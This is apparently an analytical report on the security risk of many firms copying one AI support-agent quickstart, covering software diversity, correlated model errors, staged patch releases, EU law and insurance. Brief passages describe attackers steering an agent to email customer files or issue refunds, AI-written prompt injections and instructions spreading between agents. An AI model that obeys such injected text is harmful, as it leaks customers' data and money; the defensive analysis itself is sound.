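Suppose the vendor of the support-agent quickstart learns that its order-lookup tool has an SQL injection flaw. The vendor can correct the design and try to get the correction to every firm that copied it. It can also make the copies less alike, so that an attack on one no longer works on the rest. For a known flaw, correcting the design is usually better because it removes the problem. Variety can help against flaws that nobody has found yet, but separately built systems fail together more often than one would expect.

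### One product with different secrets

Variety takes a lot of work if people have to build and learn several products, as Schneier objected. Automated diversity avoids most of this work. Developers maintain a single program, and software gives each installation its own secrets, memory layout or identifiers. An attacker has to know these details, but the people who manage the product can mostly ignore them.

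A common form of variation, address space randomisation, loads parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory. An attack that exploits a memory error often has to jump to a particular address. If the address is wrong, the program usually crashes before it can run the attacker's code.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) argues that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Fred Schneider of Cornell University (not the Schneier of the Windows debate) sets out the reasoning in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), a report on a workshop about a US Air Force plan to run almost identical software on its desktop computers.

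The report sorts attacks by the mistake they exploit. A configuration attack exploits a bad setting, such as an admin page with no password. A technology attack exploits a programming error, such as one that allows SQL injection. A trust attack exploits one system's misplaced trust in another. The report then considers how attackers would react.

1. Experts design one configuration and lock it. This stops most configuration attacks, whereas a network in which every machine has its own settings will almost certainly contain some mistakes.

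2. Attackers turn to programming errors, which all the machines now share.

3. Automated diversity makes some of those attacks unreliable, while people still have only one configuration to manage.

4. Trust attacks remain, and variety can make them easier. If the machines trust one another, an attacker can break into the weakest and use it to reach the others, so the network has to limit that trust.

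The workshop's members believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind but had no data to show it. The open MongoDB databases and OpenClaw panels suggest that bad settings are a serious problem for copied software too. Copying a quickstart gives firms the similar configurations that the Air Force planned, but experts may never have designed them for live use, and nobody locks or maintains them.

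Uniformity could also help with detection. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, in *Application Communities*, propose that copies of one program watch for faults and attacks and warn the other copies when they find one. A thousand support agents could share this work, but the firms would first need somewhere to send the warnings.

### What automatic differences cannot fix

Automated diversity keeps a program's behaviour the same, so it can't help if the behaviour itself is unsafe.

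| Flaw in the quickstart | What could differ between firms | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy has the same sample signing key | The key | One firm's key is useless against the others |
| A compiled component has a memory error | The memory layout | Many attempts crash the agent instead of taking it over |
| The agent shows any order whose number a customer quotes | The order numbers, if they are long and random | Guessing fails, but anyone who obtains a number can still see the order |
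| The order lookup allows SQL injection | The names of the database tables | A ready-made attack may fail, but the attacker can often make the database list its tables |
| The agent may email any file to anyone | Nothing useful | None |

Memory layout hardly matters for most of a support agent's code. A Python harness passes the attacker's text to the database the same way wherever the program sits in memory. Schneider lists interpreted languages, a group that normally includes Python, among the things this defence doesn't handle.

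Agents can also undo some design differences. Even if every firm gave its email tool a different random name, an attacker could write "email the customer file to this address" without knowing that name, because the model has a list of the tools and can pick the right one. The only real protection against excessive permissions is to reduce them, for example by letting the agent send email only to the customer in the conversation.

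Even against memory errors, the protection is imperfect. Attackers have defeated memory randomisation remotely, and a crash report can reveal the secret memory layout. When the defence works, the program still crashes. A shoe shop would prefer a short outage to a theft, but Schneider points out that the Air Force can't tolerate losing its systems in combat.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

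Giving each firm a different program goes further than changing a few details. Engineers have proposed a similar approach, called N-version programming, for safety-critical systems since the late 1970s. Separate teams write their own versions of the same program without consulting one another, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This works well only if different versions rarely fail on the same input.

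Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, is the best-known test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

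Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

The students hadn't copied from one another, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases.

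*Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. It uses a 1980s model in which some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If every input is equally hard, they both fail on the same 0.01% of inputs. Now suppose only a tenth of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 10% of those and on none of the rest. Each still fails on 1% overall, but they both fail on the same 0.1%, ten times as often.

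Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. They had acknowledged the experiment's limits in their own paper. It covered one problem, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, which is small for a missile system but about the size of a support agent's harness.

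Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students.

| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 27 students | 5 coding agents using 23 models |
| Languages | Pascal | Pascal, Python and Rust |
| Programs that passed the entry tests | 27 | 48 of 69 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
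| Number expected from independent failures | 127 | 115 |

Most of the shared failures in 2026 came from one geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages. In 81 of the 146 comparisons between failing programs in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

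Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group could outvote. Voting did little to prevent failures from the common mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested models on a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, discarded solutions that failed a few basic tests, and simulated votes among the rest. Groups of three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but 27% when one model wrote all three. Changing the prompt made almost no difference,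 so a firm can't get much variety by asking the same model for an unusual solution.

The models in this study were mostly small or already old by 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. But the failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a program has to accept, and attackers often look for these. Even the strongest pair of models did slightly worse than the best model alone. A firm may therefore do better with one good program than with a vote among several.

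The size of the voting benefit doesn't apply directly to the thousand firms, because they don't vote on anything, but the overlap in failures does. If ten teams write separate order-lookup tools, these experiments suggest that several tools may break on the same awkward input, although the evidence comes from mistakes in geometry rather than security flaws.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

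Firms could also keep the harness and use different models. The comparison of more than 350 models that Reid and colleagues cite comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The 60% agreement was on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, so models that picked wrong answers at random would have agreed about a third of the time. On another set, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

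More accurate models more often gave the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Switching vendors may therefore be less effective at avoiding the mistakes that better models still make.

It is unclear how much of this agreement is monoculture. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) analysed the same two sets of questions and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and a few pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models get a question wrong because they share a blind spot, this method treats the question as difficult and hides the monoculture.

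The shoe shop and the van-hire firm suffer the same harm whether their models failed because of similar training or because the question was hard. The cause does affect the remedy, because a model with different training could avoid a shared blind spot but would probably fail on a question that is hard for every model.

Forecasting experiments give higher figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures probably overstate how similar the models are. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability, so their errors point the same way even if they worked independently.

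Using several copies of one model adds very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents with the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. N such agents are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent forecasters, where r is that correlation, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

A different kind of check may be more useful than a second model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how often two systems fail together instead of assuming that different vendors make them independent. It also argues that conventional code analysers and mathematical proofs don't share a language model's blind spots, at least for the flaws they cover. The bookshop's database rule is similar because it applies whichever model the agent uses and whatever an attacker persuades the agent to request.

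### When adapting an attack becomes cheap

Variety deters criminals only while adapting an attack to another design costs more than it earns. Suppose ten designs with similar flaws are each used by 100 firms, and a criminal who earns $100 per victim has a working attack on one of them. Attacking another design would earn $10,000. If each adaptation costs $15,000, the other 900 firms escape. If an AI model cuts the cost to $500, the criminal will attack all ten designs.

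The more designs there are, the cheaper adaptation must become before variety stops protecting firms. If every firm had its own design, each adaptation would bring in only $100, so the criminal would still lose money if it cost $500. If it cost $5, even a thousand designs would offer little protection against this criminal.

Costs are already low enough to make this a practical concern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems searched for software flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and 18 previously unknown ones in real open-source code, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Finding a flaw in published code is easier than attacking a live system, but many of the skills are the same. *Climbing the Hill* found that models can also write prompt injections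 for individual targets.

Random secrets don't lose their value in this way. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and understanding the quickstart's code doesn't help an attacker guess a firm's key. The attacker would have to steal the key or bypass it. Cheap AI therefore weakens the case for a handful of different designs much more than it weakens the case for giving each installation its own key.

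AI makes variety easier too, since every firm can ask a coding agent for its own harness. But agents often write similar code for similar requests, so a thousand new harnesses could contain far fewer than a thousand distinct designs. Defenders can also use AI to repair flaws, though the patches help only if they reach the firms. The systems in the DARPA competition produced working patches for most of the flaws they found.

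### Fixing the design at its source

A safe default protects people who change nothing. In the support-agent quickstart, the administrators' page could accept connections only from the same computer, and the refund limit could start at zero. A firm would then have to decide to open the page or allow refunds. Both settings are somewhat inconvenient, and an impatient user may follow a blog post's instructions to switch them off.

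An installation script can generate a new administrator password and signing key for each firm. Nobody can then copy a sample password or key from the guide, as Sitecore's customers did with a sample key. A firm with several servers needs the same key on all of them, so the script also has to provide a safe way to share it, or somebody will write a guide with an example key.

Start-up checks catch settings that have become unsafe since installation. OpenClaw's gateway, for example, now refuses to start with a blank or published password. But if a vendor adds such a check to an existing product, support agents at firms with unsafe settings may stop working after the update. A period of warnings before the check takes effect would give those firms time to change their settings.

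Vendors could also maintain their examples to production standard. The support agent's order lookup would use parameterised queries and check who owns an order, and someone would answer security reports and publish fixes. Labelling an example "not for production" takes less work, but it helps only if everyone who copies the code reads and heeds the label. Production code is longer and harder to learn from, but the vendor can reduce this problem by putting the order lookup and permission checks in a maintained package. Each firm's copy would then contain only its product facts, its greeting and a few lines that load the package.

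Firms that already have the old code need to be told about the correction. The vendor can propose it to the owner of each public fork, but it would have to search for code that was pasted elsewhere.

Alomari, Vendome and Gyawali (2025), in *A Slicing-Based Approach for Detecting and Patching Vulnerable Code Clones*, built a tool that finds copies of vulnerable code. It compares a program before and after a security fix, picks out the variables in the changed lines, and records how the program uses them. It then looks for similar patterns in other programs and suggests the same fix. In tests, 91% of its reports were correct, and it found 75% of the vulnerable copies.

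Such searches can find copies long after a flaw has become public. Alomari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a flaw from 2006 in 28 of 42 systems that had reused the code. Nobody had previously reported it in 20 of them. But the vendor can search only public code, so the shoe shop has to run the tool on its private files itself.

### Which copies does each measure reach?

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 firms load the order-lookup tool as a package, 150 run public forks of it, and 450 have pasted its code into their own files.

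| Measure | 400 with the package | 150 with forks | 450 with pasted code | Firms that copy it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the published example or its defaults | No | No | No | Yes |
| Generate secrets at installation | Only if they reinstall | No | No | Yes |
| Release a fixed package | When they update | No | No | Yes |
| Add a start-up check to the package | When they update | No | No | Yes |
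| Propose the fix to owners of public forks | Not needed | If they merge it | No | Not needed |
| Search public code and notify the owners | Not needed | If they act on it | Only if their code is public | Not needed |
| Notify customers of the model service | If they act on it | If they act on it | If they act on it | Not needed |

The last measure is possible if the quickstart's vendor also hosts the model and is allowed to search incoming prompts for the quickstart's wording. The vendor could then email the holders of the matching accounts. This may be the only practical way to reach most of the pasted copies, though it would miss firms that had rewritten the wording or moved to another company's model.

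Combining measures can also protect firms that no single measure reaches. If 320 of the 400 package users update, 680 copies are still vulnerable, and the $50,000 attack from the earlier example remains profitable. If notices persuade another 200 firms to repair their copies, only 480 vulnerable copies remain and the attack loses money. If the attack cost only $5,000, those 480 firms would still be at risk.

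### When the fix causes the failure

A package that can deliver a repair to 400 firms can also deliver a mistake to all of them. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its product on Windows. The computers crashed when they loaded it, and many crashed again whenever they restarted.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, too late for the machines that had already loaded it, and staff had to repair many of those by hand. The machines failed together because one company could change millions of computers at once. There was no attacker, and no machine infected another.

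Urgent repairs make such mistakes more likely because they leave less time for testing. In the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe a series of outages in November 2026 at US government agencies and companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. They report that the outages appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The government said it had no indication that the outages were linked, so the series isn't evidence of one shared fault.

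AI adds to the pressure by finding flaws faster than organisations are used to fixing them. Forlini reports in *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) that some patches for flaws found by AI have caused system failures. DiMolfetta reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026) that former security officials think pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

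These outages show that a vendor needs a way to limit the damage from a bad central fix. Successful fixes rarely make the news, so it doesn't follow that central fixes do more harm than good.

### Releasing a fix in stages

In a staged release, the publisher first gives the new version to a small group, watches for problems, and then extends it to larger groups. If something goes wrong, the publisher stops the release and restores the old version. CrowdStrike had not released files of this kind in stages before the outage, and afterwards it promised to do so. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends the same precaution for patches written by AI, along with a separate check that the patch fixes the flaw.

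Suppose the vendor updates 10 of the 1,000 support agents first. If the update crashes every agent, only those 10 firms have an outage. If it crashes only the 5% of agents with an unusual setup, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 10 will fail. With 100 firms in the test group, the chance is more than 99%. The early group should therefore include firms with different setups, and the vendor may need a second stage before it releases the update to everyone.

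Waiting leaves the other firms exposed, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the published fix. Suppose attackers are already breaking into 5% of unpatched firms a day. Holding the fix back from 990 firms for one day then leads to about 50 break-ins. If the update has a 1% chance of stopping all 1,000 agents, releasing it to everyone immediately causes an average of 10 outages. Immediate release is better in this example unless an outage costs a firm at least five times as much as a break-in, or simultaneous outages would do much more harm than separate ones. If nobody is attacking yet, a day's delay does much less harm.

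Some faults also take longer to appear than any reasonable test period lasts. A crash is obvious within minutes, but an update that makes agents refund slightly too much could pass through every stage. To catch it, the vendor would have to compare refunds in the early group with those at firms still running the old version. A shared design makes differences between the groups easier to notice because their agents are otherwise alike.

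Vendors of hosted products can choose which customers receive an update first. The publisher of a quickstart usually has less control, because public package libraries normally offer the newest version to everyone. The publisher can release a trial version for volunteers, and cautious firms can wait a few days before installing any release. Waiting works only if other firms install the update sooner and report what goes wrong. If all 1,000 firms wait a week, they will all find the fault on the same day.

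## Who answers for a flaw in a copied design?

Most of these remedies require someone to do work that mainly benefits other people. The vendor would have to maintain an example it gives away, or the thousand firms would have to check code they didn't write. Each side can argue that the other is responsible.

### The publisher's case

The vendor gave the quickstart away, warned that it was an example, and can't see how the shoe shop changed the code or what data the shop connected to it. If vendors had to answer for every copy, they might stop publishing examples, and firms would write their own harnesses, perhaps with worse flaws. Open-source licences usually protect the publisher. The MIT License, which OpenAI chose for its airline demo, provides the code "as is" and disclaims liability.

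The warning reduces the publisher's responsibility most in the case of the SQLite server, which Anthropic had labelled a reference implementation and archived before Trend Micro reported the flaw. It does so less when the publisher encourages copying in its documents, as with the sample configuration in the MCP README and the example keys on Microsoft's old help page.

A publisher can't reach pasted copies of its code, but it can fix a package by releasing a new version. Anthropic had already corrected the source code of its Postgres server and only needed to release it. A licence also binds only the people who accept it, and the van-hire firm's customers, whose driving licences were sent to strangers, never agreed to the MIT License.

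### What the deploying firm controls

The shoe shop chose to put the agent online, gave it a database password and let it issue refunds. It knows that the database contains home addresses, and it can add protections that suit its own business, as the bookshop did with its database rule. Customers deal with the shop, not the vendor. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and made it honour the discount. Trout and colleagues use the case to illustrate unreliable agents.

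This argument works well for exposures that an owner created, such as an OpenClaw gateway behind a badly configured proxy, but less well for hidden flaws. GPT Researcher's developers inherited the MCP launch behaviour through two layers of other people's code, and a shoe shop would have been much less likely to notice it. Lovable holds its customers responsible for their applications' data, though many of those customers can't program.

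### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Another approach is to assign the repair to whoever can do it most cheaply. Suppose the vendor can correct the order-lookup tool for $2,000, while each of the thousand firms would spend $400 to find and repair the flaw in its own copy. If the vendor corrects the tool before anyone copies the code, the firms save $400,000. If it does so afterward, the correction doesn't reach the 450 firms that pasted the code, and they still have to spend a total of $180,000.

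The vendor can hardly claim to be surprised by the copying, since examples exist to be copied. Cyata's chief executive made this point about Anthropic's Git server. Correcting a flaw can also take very little effort, as it did for the Postgres server.

According to Trout and colleagues, American negligence law relies on a similar comparison, the Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent. If a $500 database rule would remove a 1% chance of a $100,000 leak, it prevents an expected loss of $1,000, so the shop should have added it. For the vendor, the same risk across 1,000 shops adds up to an expected loss of $1 million, far more than the $2,000 correction. But the formula applies to the vendor only if a court first decides that it owed a duty of care to strangers who copied free code.

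The incidents are consistent with dividing responsibility between the publisher, which answers for its code, its defaults and any package it still distributes, and the deploying firm, which answers for the data, permissions and network access it adds. Even with this division, nobody is well placed to repair the pasted copies.

### Why no firm pays to reduce the shared risk

Suppose a thorough security review of the quickstart would cost $50,000 and save each of the 1,000 firms an expected $500. The review is worth $500,000 to the group, but a firm that paid for it alone would lose $49,500, so each firm does better by waiting for another to pay.

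A firm that copies a popular design can also put others at risk without bearing the cost. In the earlier example, an attack on the quickstart breaks even at 500 copies, so the 501st copy makes it profitable. If a break-in costs each victim $1,000, the firm that makes that copy risks $1,000 of its own money and exposes the other 500 firms to combined losses of $500,000. It has no reason to count those losses when it chooses a quickstart, and it probably doesn't know how many copies there are.

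The vendor's incentives are mixed. A quickstart that works in five minutes attracts customers, and every password or permission a user has to set makes it slower to try. The vendor may be embarrassed if the copies fail, but the firms using them and their customers bear most of the losses.

Trout and colleagues describe research into shared AI failures as a public good, because everyone benefits and no single firm gains enough to fund it. For agents that interact across organisations, Reid and colleagues similarly find gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, which leaves some risks with no existing party to manage them.

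### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027.

One duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, including flaws in components from other companies. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, they must send a first notice within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours and a complete report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The attacks on LiteLLM came to light in June, before this duty began.

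Two of the later requirements are directly relevant to unsafe examples. The Act's annex, which the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, requires manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with a "secure by default configuration", unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. An administrators' page open to the internet without a password would be hard to defend as a secure default. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

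Under the European Union regulation, a company that sells a support-agent program built from the quickstart would be a manufacturer and would have to exercise due diligence over the code it took from others, including free code. The regulation suggests checking whether a component receives regular security updates, searching public vulnerability databases for it, or running extra tests. Checking for updates would have raised doubts about the archived Postgres server, though a database search could easily have missed its flaw.

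The regulation also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component to repair it, inform the maintainer and, where applicable, share the fix. This could spread repairs among companies that sell products built on the same code, if the component still has a maintainer who will accept them.

The shoe shop probably isn't a manufacturer, because it doesn't supply its agent to anyone. Customers only use it through a web page. The Commission's final guidance, as quoted by Lewis Silkin, says that remotely run software is not a product merely because people can access it, and that a website is not a product either. That could change if the agent supported an app or device that the shop supplied. Either way, EU data-protection law still applies to the shop's customer records.

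### Does the Act reach a free example?

The Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* says that sample or demo code in tutorials and training materials doesn't count as placed on the market. The Commission published the final guidance on 27 July. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, it generally excludes code shared in public repositories without commercial intent. Hosting such code doesn't by itself bring a site like GitHub or npm under the Act.

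Free code can still be commercial if its publisher makes money through it. For example, the European Commission's draft treats a free program for private internet connections as commercial because its users can pay for extra servers. A quickstart that sends every question to the vendor's paid model looks similar.

The vendor could reply that users can connect the code to another company's model, or cite the draft's example of a free command-line tool that stays outside the Act even though its publisher sells optional training. The MCP example servers are easier to defend as non-commercial than a quickstart tied to one model, because they implement an open standard. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

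The Act also sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use without placing it on the market themselves. One example in the European Commission's draft comes close to a reference design. A company that sells an operating system also publishes free libraries as reference implementations for its users, and this makes it the steward of those libraries.

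A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws and severe incidents, though under the draft, its reporting duties depend on the kind of support it gives. According to the European Commission's page on open-source software, stewards don't face administrative fines under the Act.

The maintained Git server fits this category better than the archived SQLite server, because a steward has to provide sustained support. The rule could therefore discourage maintenance, since a publisher that maintains its examples takes on legal duties that it may escape by abandoning them, even if thousands of people still use the code. The effect is probably small, since the duties are light compared with the work of maintaining the code.

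Orrick explains that an individual who offers a free version of a program falls outside the Act. OpenClaw began as one developer's weekend project. If he earned nothing from it, the Act wouldn't have required him to give it safe defaults, however many people installed it.

### Product liability and default passwords

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. Failing to provide security updates could trigger this liability. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

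The directive treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also excludes "mere source code", though the European Commission's draft adds that national law may still make the code's publisher liable. A Python quickstart is hard to classify as either source code or software, because a computer can run the published text directly. Still, a free example seems unlikely to fall under the directive unless its publisher makes money through it.

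The directive would also do little for the victims in most of this report's examples. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted private data. The shoe shop couldn't use it to recover stolen business income, and copying a customer's address doesn't destroy or corrupt it.

The United Kingdom has banned universal default passwords on consumer connected devices since 29 April 2024, under its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one. The rule addresses the weakness that the Mirai malware exploited, but the law covers products such as cameras and routers, so it doesn't apply to a code repository whose example contains a shared password.

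| Rule | Applies from | Could it reach a free example repository? | Whom it reaches more clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU manufacturer duties, including secure defaults | 11 December 2027, with reporting since 11 September 2026 | Only if the publisher makes money through the example | Companies that sell software containing copied code |
| EU steward duties | Mostly 11 December 2027 | Yes, if an organisation gives it sustained support and intends it for commercial use | Organisations that maintain free components |
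| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Unlikely, if the supply is non-commercial | Makers of products that injure people or damage private property |
| UK password ban | 29 April 2024 | No | Businesses that make, import or sell consumer devices |

### How insurers see a shared design

An insurer that covers all 1,000 firms pays for everyone's losses, so unlike any single firm, it has a reason to care about the whole group. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the build-up of claims from a common source. Trout and colleagues divide it into three kinds.

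| Kind of risk | How the losses arise | Example with the support agents |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | Many systems depend on one thing that fails | The hosted model goes down and all the agents stop |
| Correlated losses | The same outside trigger harms deployments that don't depend on one another | Criminals learn of the SQL injection flaw and attack the copies separately |
| Systemic interaction | Agents affect one another | One agent passes a malicious instruction to another, which passes it on |

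The boundary between a single point of failure and a source of correlated losses isn't always clear. Trout and colleagues put a bug in a widely used application in the first category and a flaw in MCP in the second. Pasted quickstart code is closer to the MCP case, because there is no central system the vendor could switch off or repair.

Court rulings can also cause correlated losses. If a court found one shop negligent for running an example unchanged, claims against the other 999 would become more likely to succeed on the same day, even though their agents had not changed.

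Few insurers charge explicitly for these risks. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that never mention AI but may cover losses it causes. Insurers call this silent coverage. It can leave the insurer and the customer unsure what the policy covers until somebody makes a claim, and the insurer can't tell how many of its customers use agents.

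Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own. By the time of the July 2026 report, US regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms.

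Some specialist insurers now sell AI-specific cover, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much. They also recommend that insurers exclude, at least for now, losses from failures at the companies that supply the models, because no individual customer can control those failures.

These exclusions may be hard to apply to a copied agent. The standard wording defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, which describes the support agent's model. But if a thief used SQL injection to steal the shoe shop's customer records, the shop could argue that an ordinary programming mistake caused the loss. An exclusion for model failures raises a similar problem. Trout and colleagues warn that, without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a mistake in the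 customer's configuration.

Low policy limits protect an insurer from one very large claim but not from many moderate ones. A thousand policies with a limit of $1 million each could still cost the insurer $1 billion.

Policies also need to define what counts as one loss. Suppose an attacker makes the shoe shop's agent issue 300 refunds of $50, and the shop pays the first $10,000 of each claim. If the refunds count as one claim, the insurer pays $5,000 of the $15,000 loss. If they count as 300 claims, the insurer pays nothing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

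Trout and colleagues think insurers could fund safety work as well as limit their own losses. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and insurers later paid for car crash tests. They could likewise fund the $50,000 review that no shoe shop would buy. Many of the report's authors work in insurance, and its lead author works for a company that maintains an AI safety standard, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Competing insurers also face a version of the shops' problem, because a review that one of them funds would reduce claims for the others.

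### What standards ask about defaults and inventories

Standards can turn a general duty of care into specific tasks. Trout and colleagues compare four that apply to AI. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out management principles with little technical instruction. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends technical measures but doesn't require them. STAR for AI and AIUC-1 are more specific. AIUC-1, which Trout's employer maintains, also requires agents to pass tests every quarter.

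For permissions, the report describes a "rule of two" as good practice. An agent should be able to do at most two of these things:

- process untrusted text
- read private data
- communicate with outsiders or make significant changes

The support agent reads customers' messages, looks up private orders and issues refunds, so a quickstart with all three enabled would break the rule from the start. A vendor could comply by leaving refunds off until the firm has added human approval or another safeguard.

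Legal standards for secure defaults aren't ready. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard can benefit from a presumption that its product complies, but the EU had recognised none by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

In its framework, NIST asks organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems. This would help a large company find a forgotten support agent, but the inventory might not record where the agent's code came from. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track how many agents share a model, a cloud host or a tool interface, and say that nobody does this systematically. They don't suggest tracking which example a firm copied its harness from.

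The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to providing a record of shared code. It requires manufacturers to produce a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. Authorities can request these lists to assess how heavily the EU depends on particular components. The lists could show how many commercial products include the quickstart's package, but they would leave out the shoe shop if it only runs the agent on its own website.

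Even a manufacturer's list could omit pasted code, which many security scanners also miss. A firm can keep track of the code it pastes by recording the page it copied from and the date. If the vendor later announces a flaw, the firm can tell whether the warning applies to its code.
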